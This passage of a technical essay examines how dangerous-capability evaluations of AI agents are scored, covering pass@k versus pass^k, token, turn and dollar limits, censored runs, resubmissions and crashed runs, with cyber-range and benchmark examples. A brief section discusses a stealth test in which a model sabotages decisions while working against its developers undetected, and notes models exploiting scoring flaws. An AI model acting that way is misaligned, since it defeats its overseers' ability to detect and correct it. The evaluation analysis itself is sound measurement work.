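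Ordinary variation between runs can produce a fivefold jump. In a made-up example that doesn't use DeepMind's scores, one of ten runs scores 0.9, another scores 0.6 and the other eight score zero, for an average of 0.15. If we pick six of the ten at random and keep the best score, the group includes the 0.9 run 60% of the time. Another 26.7% of the time it includes the 0.6 run but not the 0.9 run, and otherwise it has only zeros. The expected best score is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.267 \times 0.6$, or 0.70. A model that usually fails can therefore look close to a human expert when evaluators count only its best attempt.

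If the person using the model can score each attempt, they can keep the best one, so the best-of-several score describes what they would actually get. This is the case in much machine learning research, where a team can measure whether a program runs faster. If nobody knows the scores until later, the average of single runs is a better estimate of what the user would get.

AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. AI Lab Watch attributes the gap to Anthropic's elicitation. Anthropic said only that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the counting rule.

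### Anthropic's ten tries

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Its first version treated a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of autonomy tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate itself. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, according to a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch. Anthropic reasoned that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, developers can probably easily improve it to pass far more often.

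A comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule from a later Anthropic evaluation report. The rule set a "yellow line", or early warning, for a suite of five tasks that would each take a human expert 2 to 8 hours. The model crossed the line if it passed half the tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as passing a task.

This rule was much more cautious than "50%" suggests. The model needed to pass three of the five tasks, so three successes in 50 runs, or 6%, could be enough. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each run of every task. It would pass any one task 65% of the time and cross the yellow line 77% of the time, even though its pass@1 is only 10%. Anthropic reasoned that a 10% success rate should cause concern, but the rule would miss such a model about a quarter of the time.

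Anthropic treats an occasional success as a forecast of what the model could do after more work on prompts, tools or training. This differs from the usual case for pass@k because it doesn't assume that an attacker will try ten times. AI Lab Watch reports a supporting case, in which other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised performance on one set from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch says that it cherry-picked its examples, so this case shows that better elicitation can raise a low score a lot, but not how often it does.

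According to AI Lab Watch, by the time of models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the model only one attempt on AI research tasks. AI Lab Watch treats this as a step back from Anthropic's earlier plan. The ten-try rule in that plan covered a suite of autonomy tasks, so the two practices aren't perfectly comparable. But a developer who keeps a 50% threshold and switches from ten tries to one makes the threshold much harder to reach. Lowering the threshold at the same time, for example to a pass@1 of 10%, would avoid this and give a more precise measurement from the same number of runs.

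### Which score fits which threat

AI Lab Watch argues that models should get several attempts because real-world users usually get many tries or can easily pick the best of several outputs. This is convincing when the user can recognise a success and a failure has little consequence. Finding a hidden flag in a private copy of some software meets both conditions, since the flag either works or doesn't and nobody else notices the failures.

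An evaluator can estimate how much failures cost. If a run costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per success is $C/p$. At \$50 a run and a 5% success rate, each success costs about \$1,000, which might put off a hobbyist but not a criminal group. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says the cost per success must include failed attempts, recovery and the effort of reviewing the work. Review can account for most of the total. If an expert has to spend a day checking each output, twenty outputs are expensive even if the model runs cost little.

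A novice who asks for help with a difficult laboratory procedure and gets ten different answers may have no way of knowing which one is right. In that case, the model's pass@10 overstates what the novice can do with it, and pass@1 is the more realistic score. Even an imperfect way of choosing could help, such as taking a majority vote, asking another model or paying someone with more knowledge. That is a reason to measure best-of-n with the selector the novice would really have, rather than assume a perfect one.

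Pass@k is meaningless on some tests. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of answering it correctly at least once in ten attempts. More attempts also give a model more chances to exploit a flaw in the scoring software. Pass@k should therefore be used only on tasks where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, and someone should check the successes.

A failed attempt can also affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the standard estimators assume exchangeable trials, which holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. An evaluator can meet this condition by resetting a simulated network after every run, but an attacker can't undo the changes that failed attempts make to a company's network or what its security team learns from them.

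A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$p\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r=(1-p)(1-d).$$

The formula reduces to pass@k when failures are never noticed ($d=0$) and to pass@1 when every failure is noticed ($d=1$). With a 30% success rate and ten attempts, the chance of success is 97% at $d=0$, 80% at $d=0.1$, 46% at $d=0.5$ and 30% at $d=1$. So even a defender who notices half of the failures removes most of the advantage of retrying.

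An attacker who gets only one attempt per target can still move on to other targets. One attempt at each of 100 organisations, at a 5% success rate, yields five successes on average, and the 95 failures don't matter to the attacker. Pass@1 is the right measure for this kind of attacker, but it has to be multiplied by the number of targets to give the expected number of successes, so even a 5% score is alarming. If the targets all run similar software, the outcomes will tend to be correlated, and the attacker could have far more than five successes or none.

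Pass^k suits threats that a single failure would end. It comes from settings such as customer service and factory maintenance. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of industrial agents, uses it because operators can't practically keep retrying. The closest equivalent among dangerous capabilities is a model that works against its own developers and has to stay undetected. In Decision Sabotage, one of Google's stealth tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 45% of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would succeed ten times in a row 0.03% of the time and at least once in ten attempts 99.7% of the time.

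Whether the 0.03% is reassuring depends on how much damage a single undetected act could do. If the model has to keep up a deception for months, pass^k describes the threat well. If one act is enough, the 99.7% matters more, provided that the developer doesn't catch an earlier failure and shut the model down. A low pass^k is also a poor basis for a general rule-out claim. Kimi-K3 scored 17.6% on pass^20, which would look like a serious limitation to a company that needs reliable work, but someone who needed only one success in twenty tries would have got it on 94% of the tasks.

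## Token, turn and time limits on a run

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k all classify each run as a success or a failure, but a run that reaches a limit isn't really either. The evaluator knows that the agent hadn't succeeded by then, but not what it would have done next. Statisticians call such a run censored, and they face the same problem when a medical trial ends before some patients have recovered.

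Evaluators nearly always count a run cut off by a limit as a failure. AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains that reaching a limit ends the run early without causing an error. The software then scores whatever output exists, almost always as incorrect. An agent one turn away from finding the flag gets the same zero as one that spent hours repeating a failed command.

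### Reading lower limits from one long run

Evaluators can recover part of the lost information by recording when each success happened. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that run $i$ had used when the agent first submitted a correct answer, with $\kappa_i=\infty$ if it never did. The success curve is the share of the $N$ runs that had succeeded by $t$ tokens:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

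where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the invented flag task's log, without the crash, shows successes at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 million tokens. One agent uses up its submissions at 1.5 million, and the other five are still working at the limit of 2 million. The score is then 0% at 0.5 million tokens, 11% at 1 million, 22% at 1.5 million and 33% at 2 million. Running the test once gives the evaluator the score at every lower limit as well. The log doesn't show the score at 3 million, so it makes sense to set the limit as high as the money allows and publish the whole curve.

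Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, did this with dollars instead of tokens. They ran agents on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of \$2.10 per run. They then went through the logs and counted runs that had spent more than \$0.80 as failures. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%. The lower limit therefore widened the gap between the two models from about 20 points to about 36.

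This method assumes that the agent would have made the same choices under the lower limit. That is reasonable for Kassianik and colleagues' agents, which couldn't see their cost or token limits, but an agent that can see its budget may behave differently. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see their remaining budget chose different strategies depending on whether it was high or low, and got better results with fewer resources. Without this information, one agent made direct searches until its budget ran out and failed to answer the question.

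Training can strengthen an agent's tendency to adapt to its step limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that learned to group more tool calls into each step when they had fewer steps. The first 50 steps of such an agent's 500-step run could look quite unlike a run in which it knew it had only 50. Using those first 50 steps to estimate its score under a 50-step limit would probably give a number that is too low.

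It isn't clear how much this matters for frontier models. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, as they worked, how much more budget they would need. Stronger agents weren't reliably better at this, and the correlation between general ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35. An evaluator who tells the agent its limit can check for the problem directly by making a few real runs at a low limit and comparing the results with the curve.

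### The AISI–Irregular study

Tight limits used to affect results less. According to AISI, many older models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised costs without improving results. A March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true. Each organisation ran a subset of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI limited runs to 50 million total tokens and Irregular to 1,000 turns, and both used scaffolds that let agents keep track of their earlier work.

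The larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but helped the newer ones more. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That 8% counts tasks solved at least once, so it doesn't mean pass@1 rose by 8 points. The result matters most for rule-out claims, because an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have listed all of those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

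AISI's success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget:

$$s(B)\approx a+b\log_2 B.$$

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$, to the success rate. AISI's hypothetical model, which went from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, gains 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 30% to 50% would take about 660 million tokens. The trend can't continue past 100%, but while it holds, each further point takes more tokens than the last.

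At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid around \$10 per run on average and always less than \$60. Irregular's averages ranged from under \$1 on easy challenges to nearly \$100 on a few of the hardest. At AISI's average, running a suite of 71 tasks five times each would cost about \$3,550 per model, which a government institute or a large developer can easily afford. Ruling out rare successes is more expensive. It takes 300 straight failures to bring the upper bound on pass@10 below 10%, which would cost around \$3,000 for a single task, and probably more, since failed runs tend to use more of their budget.

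AISI notes that its study covered only cyber tasks and couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It also says there were too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. The study provides good evidence that larger budgets raise scores on these tasks, but weaker evidence of how much.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed cost per success as a way to judge whether an attack is economically feasible. The previous section's formula for it, $C/p$, had a fixed cost per run, but here the cost and the success rate both depend on the limit:

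$$\text{cost per success at limit } B=\frac{\text{average cost of a run stopped at } B}{s(B)}.$$

With tokens as the cost, the nine runs of the flag task give these results:

| Limit per run | Successes | Tokens used in all nine runs | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0 | 4.5 million | no successes |
| 1.0 million | 1 | 9.0 million | 9.0 million |
| 1.5 million | 2 | 12.7 million | 6.4 million |
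| 1.7 million | 3 | 13.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 2.0 million | 3 | 15.4 million | 5.1 million |

As the limit on a run increases, the cost per success falls and then rises. It is very high at low limits because the evaluator pays for runs that stop before they can succeed. It falls as long as the next success costs less than the average so far, and rises once most of the extra tokens go to agents that are stuck. AISI and Irregular saw this pattern on their own difficult challenges.

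AISI suggests using the point where tokens per success are lowest to choose a budget that captures most of the capability without using more tokens than necessary. One problem with this rule for dangerous capability tests is that the lowest point in the log may not be the true one. If the five unfinished runs had all captured the flag at 3 million tokens, the average would have dropped to about 2.6 million tokens per success, well below the apparent minimum, which occurs at a budget of 1.7 million.

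The other problem is that the limit with the lowest cost per success suits only some attackers. Someone who can retry freely gets successes most cheaply by stopping each run there and starting again. A well-funded attacker with one chance at a target would keep going, because the success rate can still rise beyond that point. An evaluator who wants to rule out that attacker's success needs a higher limit, ideally one where the success rate has stopped rising.

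### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues extended this work beyond cyber tasks in June 2026. Their main experiment tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five without. All of the nearly 24,000 runs used the same scaffold.

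For each benchmark, the study compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at its own much larger one. The table gives the average gain across models with its spread. The last column, which isn't from the study, divides the gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
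|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |

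The spreads on the two largest gains are nearly as big as the gains, so the average gain is a poor predictor of any one model's gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so each was worth more than 8 points.

TerminalBench gained almost as much per doubling of its budget as FrontierMath did, but its budget rose by only 37%, which makes it look as if it has little left to gain. None of the six models had plateaued on TerminalBench by McFadyen and colleagues' own test, under which a curve is flat if it rises at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens between half the limit and the full limit.

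The study also included earlier AISI data on two cyber tests, with five runs per task. All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. So even a very large budget gave only a lower bound on most of these models' cyber capability.

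The share of runs that ran out of tokens also shows how much a larger token budget could have helped. When agents learned whether their submissions were correct, they solved TerminalBench tasks in 65.8% of runs and ran out of tokens in 13.2%. Most of the other runs ended because the software detected that the agent was repeating the same answer. With unlimited tokens and the same stopping rule, the success rate could therefore have been between 65.8% and 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs ran out of tokens, so more tokens alone could hardly have raised the score.

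### One point or 25 percent

AISI's July 2026 blog post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, which appears to contradict the small gains the paper reports on these software tasks (1.3 and 0.3 points).

The main reason is that the comparisons start from different token budgets. The blog post starts at 1 million tokens for both benchmarks, while the paper starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement happens at budgets below the paper's starting points.

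The units probably differ too, with the blog post giving relative increases and the paper giving percentage points. The blog post also gives a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, but the paper's gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are about 12 points, over ranges at least as wide. Both software benchmarks had average scores of about 66% at the largest budgets, so a 25% relative increase to that level would be roughly 13 points.

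The paper's starting points also call for some caution, because neither software benchmark's leaderboard sets a token limit. TerminalBench limits each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, and SWE-Bench Pro allows 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their own agents had used when they would have reached each limit, then measured the gain from the top of each range. The median time limit on TerminalBench is only 15 minutes, so an ordinary test of that benchmark probably misses more than 1.3 points.

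### Why limits cut off the longest tasks first

A single token limit doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and they followed a power law:

$$\text{tokens needed}\propto(\text{human time})^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.7\text{ to }1.0.$$

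If a task takes a human twice as long, the agent needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, so the trend isn't just a result of agents wasting tokens on long tasks. A token limit can therefore be ample for short tasks but make long ones impossible, and the benchmark's average doesn't show which tasks the agent had too few tokens to complete.

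No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If that task lies on the trend, a limit of 10 million tokens would stop any agent, however capable, from finishing tasks longer than about 4 to 7 hours. This is a rough estimate from one task, which may use unusually many tokens for its length. AISI estimates that the best models already succeed 80% of the time at two-hour cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens, which is slightly better than should be possible by this calculation.

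By AISI's rule of thumb, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. These figures rise faster than the power law. With an exponent of 1, if an hour-long task used 5 million tokens, a 40-hour task would use 200 million. AISI's figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

The trend may be too low for long tasks, because it includes only tasks that some agent solved. It therefore leaves out long tasks that need more tokens than any evaluator allowed. Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, gives some idea of how many tokens such tasks might need. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on the benchmark to make progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

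### Where more tokens don't help

HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve, with the score barely changing as the token budget grew more than 600-fold. Almost every run ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, so the agents never came close to using 10 million tokens. A different scaffold that makes better use of the budget might still raise the score.

AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and help less when feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. If this is right, capture-the-flag tasks are among the tests where a tight token budget understates capability most, and a flat curve on medical questions is weak evidence that extra tokens wouldn't improve results on cyber attack tests.

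Long runs can also be an inefficient use of tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended tasks as they used more tokens. Agents improved quickly at first and then slowed, while human contestants improved at an increasing rate. Eventually, the agents would have done better by using the same number of tokens on several fresh starts. A success curve from single long runs may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by restarting, whether the curve is flat or still rising slowly.

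Kassianik and colleagues found that raising the spending limit affected attack and defence tasks differently. Besides Cybench, they tested agents on 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public exercise in which analysts investigate security incidents by searching logs. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash from \$2.10 to \$4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. They argue that the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key evidence.

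That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the spending limit wasn't what held the agent back. DeepSeek's runs cost \$0.47 on average under the lower spending limit, and it earned no points from runs that cost more than \$0.80. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of its 93 runs at the lower spending limit and 14 at the higher one. Some of those runs might have found the answer with more messages.

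GPT-5.5 also showed the opposite pattern, with spending beyond \$0.80 adding 6.9 points on the defensive questions and 2.6 on Cybench, where it had little room left to improve. Memory may also flatten the defensive curves, because an agent that already knows an answer doesn't need a larger budget. Given only the question and no tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, perhaps because the answers had been in its training data. The study supports the claim that the value of extra spending depends on the task and the model, but not a general rule that defence gains little from it.

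### What a limit counts

Limits in tokens, turns, dollars and hours aren't interchangeable, and token limits can differ in which tokens they count. In AISI's Inspect, a token limit normally counts all tokens, including reasoning and cached input. Evaluators can instead count only output, which includes reasoning, or give input a lower weight.

Suppose an agent takes 100 turns. In each one it writes 300 tokens and gets 700 back from its tools, and it rereads the whole transcript every time. AISI's sample price list for Claude Sonnet 5.5 charges \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens. With caching, the agent pays \$2.50 per million to store new input and \$0.10 per million to reread it. This one run then has all of the following sizes:

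| Unit | Size of the run |
|---|---|
| Turns | 100 |
| Output tokens | 30,000 |
| Output tokens plus a tenth of input tokens | 525,000 |
| All tokens | 4.98 million |
| Dollars, with caching | about \$1 |
| Dollars, without caching | about \$10 |

A limit of one million tokens would not affect this run if it counted only output tokens, but would stop it before the halfway point if it counted all tokens. The ratio of total tokens to output tokens also changes with the length of the run. Without summaries to shorten the transcript, 200 turns would produce twice as much output but use about 20 million tokens in total, four times as many.

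In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens on its cyber tasks and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, and referred readers to an earlier report for the definition of weighted tokens. If input counted for a tenth, as in the example above, 1 million weighted tokens would be about 9.5 million total tokens for a run like that one. Readers who took the figure for a total would underestimate the budget by a factor of about nine. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) notes that CAISI's SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and names token budgets as one likely reason, along with prompts and scaffolds.

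A turn limit doesn't cap how much an agent does, because an agent can put any amount of work into one turn. The agents that learned to group their tool calls got more done in each turn, so a limit of 100 turns lets them do more work than an agent that makes one call at a time. A dollar limit reflects what an attacker would pay, but as tokens get cheaper, the same \$10 buys a longer run, and an old result at that limit starts to understate what \$10 can achieve.

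Clock time depends on the speed of the servers and tools as well as on the agent. *DecompGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing algorithms, found a rank correlation of only 0.47 between the average time and the average tokens that eleven models used, so a fast model may still use many tokens. The token counts weren't fully comparable either, because each provider defines cached and reasoning tokens in its own way. Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which excludes most waiting, such as queuing for a busy model. This is fairer to an agent when servers are slow, but a run can last much longer than its stated limit.

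Most tests apply several limits at once, and the one that stops an agent may not be the one the report emphasizes. On benchmarks that used tools, McFadyen and colleagues cut off any tool call after 180 seconds, so an agent with millions of tokens left still couldn't run a ten-minute computation in one call. In the DeepSeek runs on BOTS v1, the dollar limit doubled while the message limit stayed the same. Reporting how many runs each limit ended would show readers which one was lowering the score.

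## Resubmitted answers, divided budgets and excluded runs

In the invented flag task, letting each agent submit three answers instead of one raised pass@1 from 22% to 33%. The model, the token limit and the nine runs were the same. A pass@1 score comes from single runs, but readers also need to know how many answers each run allowed and which runs the evaluator excluded. Pass@10 is also ambiguous because the ten runs can each get a full token budget or share one.

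### Several answers in one run

McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run. In runs without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In runs with feedback, it reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, its score), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. After each unsuccessful submission, the software prompted the agent to refine its answer or try something quite different. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

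The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the end of the run. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this comparison the study split its scores at the median, 0.38, to separate successes from failures.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
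|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark, but feedback made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam. About 24% of the agents' first answers there were correct. By the end of the run, about 50% of agents with feedback had submitted a correct answer, compared with about 33% of those without. Feedback also had a smaller but statistically significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the difference could be due to chance.

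One likely reason for the large effect is that an agent tends to stick with its answer unless it learns that the answer is wrong. The study's software ended a run after three equivalent submissions in a row, which happened in 98% of the runs without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam and 46% of the runs with feedback.

Counting any correct submission is generous when the agent gets no feedback. An agent can submit a wrong answer, then the right one, then another wrong one, and get full credit without identifying which was right. A user who asked it for one answer might well have got a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues also tried scoring only the first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a correct answer kept it. This must refer to scoring the last submission,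 since 12.7 points of the no-feedback score came from submissions after the first. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The choice of scoring rule matters less when the model gets feedback on its submissions. AISI scored only the final submission on its 71 capture-the-flag tasks, but if a run stops at the first correct flag, that flag is also the final submission.

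Unlimited submissions also make guessing worthwhile if there are few plausible answers. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with feedback could work through the options. Short codes have the same weakness. An agent making 999 different guesses would find a random four-digit number about 10% of the time, but would have almost no chance of finding a long random flag.

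Whether feedback makes a test unrealistic depends on what the user could find out without the evaluator. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that success in a cyber attack is usually obvious, because the attacker gains access or obtains hidden information. Telling an agent that its flag is correct therefore adds little to what an attacker would see anyway. Some goals, such as staying undetected, are harder to check, so this reasoning doesn't apply to every part of an attack.

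Expert advice usually comes without feedback on whether it is correct. So for a novice attempting a difficult laboratory procedure, the 24% for first answers on Humanity's Last Exam would be a better guide than the 50% that agents reached with feedback.

### One long run or ten short ones

Suppose an evaluator has $B$ tokens to spend on a task. A single run succeeds with probability $s(B)$, the success rate at that limit. Dividing the tokens equally among $k$ independent runs gives

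$$1-\bigl(1-s(B/k)\bigr)^k,$$

which is pass@k with a smaller budget for each run. Dividing gives the agent more fresh starts, but it can stop every run before the agent gets anywhere.

In the flag task, 11% of runs had succeeded by 1 million tokens and 33% by 2 million. If those are the true rates, one run of 2 million tokens has a 33% chance of success, compared with 21% for two runs of 1 million. With 20 million tokens, dividing the budget works better. Ten runs of 2 million would succeed at least once 98% of the time, while one long run could reach at most 89% because one agent in nine had already used up its submissions.

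McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by reanalysing their runs at the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs sharing the total | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
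| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, dividing the token budget among ten runs beat using it all on one run even when the budget was small. On HealthBench, ten runs began to score higher when each had only about 2,300 tokens, enough for a short answer. On the other three benchmarks, where the agent works with tools, ten runs scored higher only once each had between 500,000 and 3 million tokens. With less than that, pass@10 would have been lower than pass@1 for the same total budget.

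The 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam is a pass@10 score, so it reflects what users would get only if someone can recognise the right answer among the ten. The largest gains from dividing the budget came on benchmarks where users are least likely to be able to do this.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench too. The trend covers only six models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, but the reason may be that newer models are better at recovering from mistakes without a fresh start. If the trend holds, an evaluator who keeps dividing the budget as before could understate the newest models' capabilities the most.

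McFadyen and colleagues left AISI's cyber tasks out of this analysis. Wei and colleagues studied the same choice on cyber tasks with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. Their main comparison used 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a high school competition. They assumed an attacker had 8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a total cost of less than \$36. The attacker could use that compute for more runs, more turns per run, or other improvements to the agent.

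Longer runs can use up such a budget quickly. Suppose it covers 30 runs of 20 turns. If every turn used the same amount, it would also cover 12 runs of 50 turns. If the amount used per turn instead grows in proportion to the length of the transcript, a 50-turn run uses about six times as much as a 20-turn run, and the budget covers only about five 50-turn runs. The actual number depends on how well the software reuses earlier computation.

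In Wei and colleagues' study, the agent scored higher with more runs and with more turns, with diminishing returns for both. Extra turns were often wasted because the agent repeated the same command or because the transcript grew too long for the model to read. The scaffold had no good way to shorten the transcript. Current scaffolds usually have one, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

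The best use of the 8 hours was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed run, which beat plain repetition and took only one extra model call per attempt. Because each run started with instructions revised after earlier failures, the runs were no longer independent, and Wei and colleagues couldn't use the usual pass@k estimator. They counted a task as solved if any attempt in the sequence succeeded, but still called the result pass@k. Readers therefore need to know whether the attempts in a pass@k result were independent or built on earlier ones.

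Under the 8-hour budget, the attacker could improve on the baseline by more than 40%, from a pass@1 of 58% with 20 turns to a score above 81%. Part of that increase comes from comparing pass@k with pass@1, and the model may be no better on any single attempt. The comparison is still fair for an attacker who can reset the target and recognise success. For targets that can't be reset, Wei and colleagues compared pass@1 scores.

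Wei and colleagues call a target "stateful" if an attacker cannot restore it and try again. McFadyen and colleagues use the word for any task where the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes during a run. A private copy of some software is stateful only in McFadyen and colleagues' sense, because an attacker can restore the copy.

METR had already divided a fixed total budget in this way for RE-Bench in 2024, using hours instead of tokens. An 8-hour budget could mean one 8-hour run or the best of sixteen 30-minute runs. The best of sixteen 8-hour runs would take 128 hours, which makes it a very different measurement. A best-of-16 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the total time or the time per run.

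### When the infrastructure fails

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one more short.

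GPT-6 Astra's score is 100% if the interrupted run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. The one-sided 95% lower bounds on its true success rate are 76% and 66%, respectively. Either way, the model can clearly do the task, so the choice hardly affects the conclusion here, but it could decide whether a model scoring near a threshold had crossed it.

Dropping interrupted runs is fair if faults are equally likely to interrupt successes and failures. Often they aren't, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose half of a model's runs would succeed after 10 hours and the other half would fail after 40, and the servers have a 1% chance of crashing each hour. About 90% of the successes would finish, but only 67% of the failures would. The success rate among finished runs would then be 57% instead of 50%.

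Repeating each crashed run until an attempt finishes gives the same 57%, because slow failures are still more likely to crash and be replaced. Resuming from a saved copy of the interrupted run would avoid the problem, if the scaffold and network allow it. Otherwise, the evaluator can report two scores, one counting crashed runs as failures and the other counting them as successes. For GPT-6 Astra, these are 92% and 100%.

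The runs are long enough to make this a practical concern. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. These are the amounts used, and Help Net Security doesn't give the limits. The limits make little difference for these two models, which succeeded in every completed run, but they matter much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a tight limit could have caused its failures.

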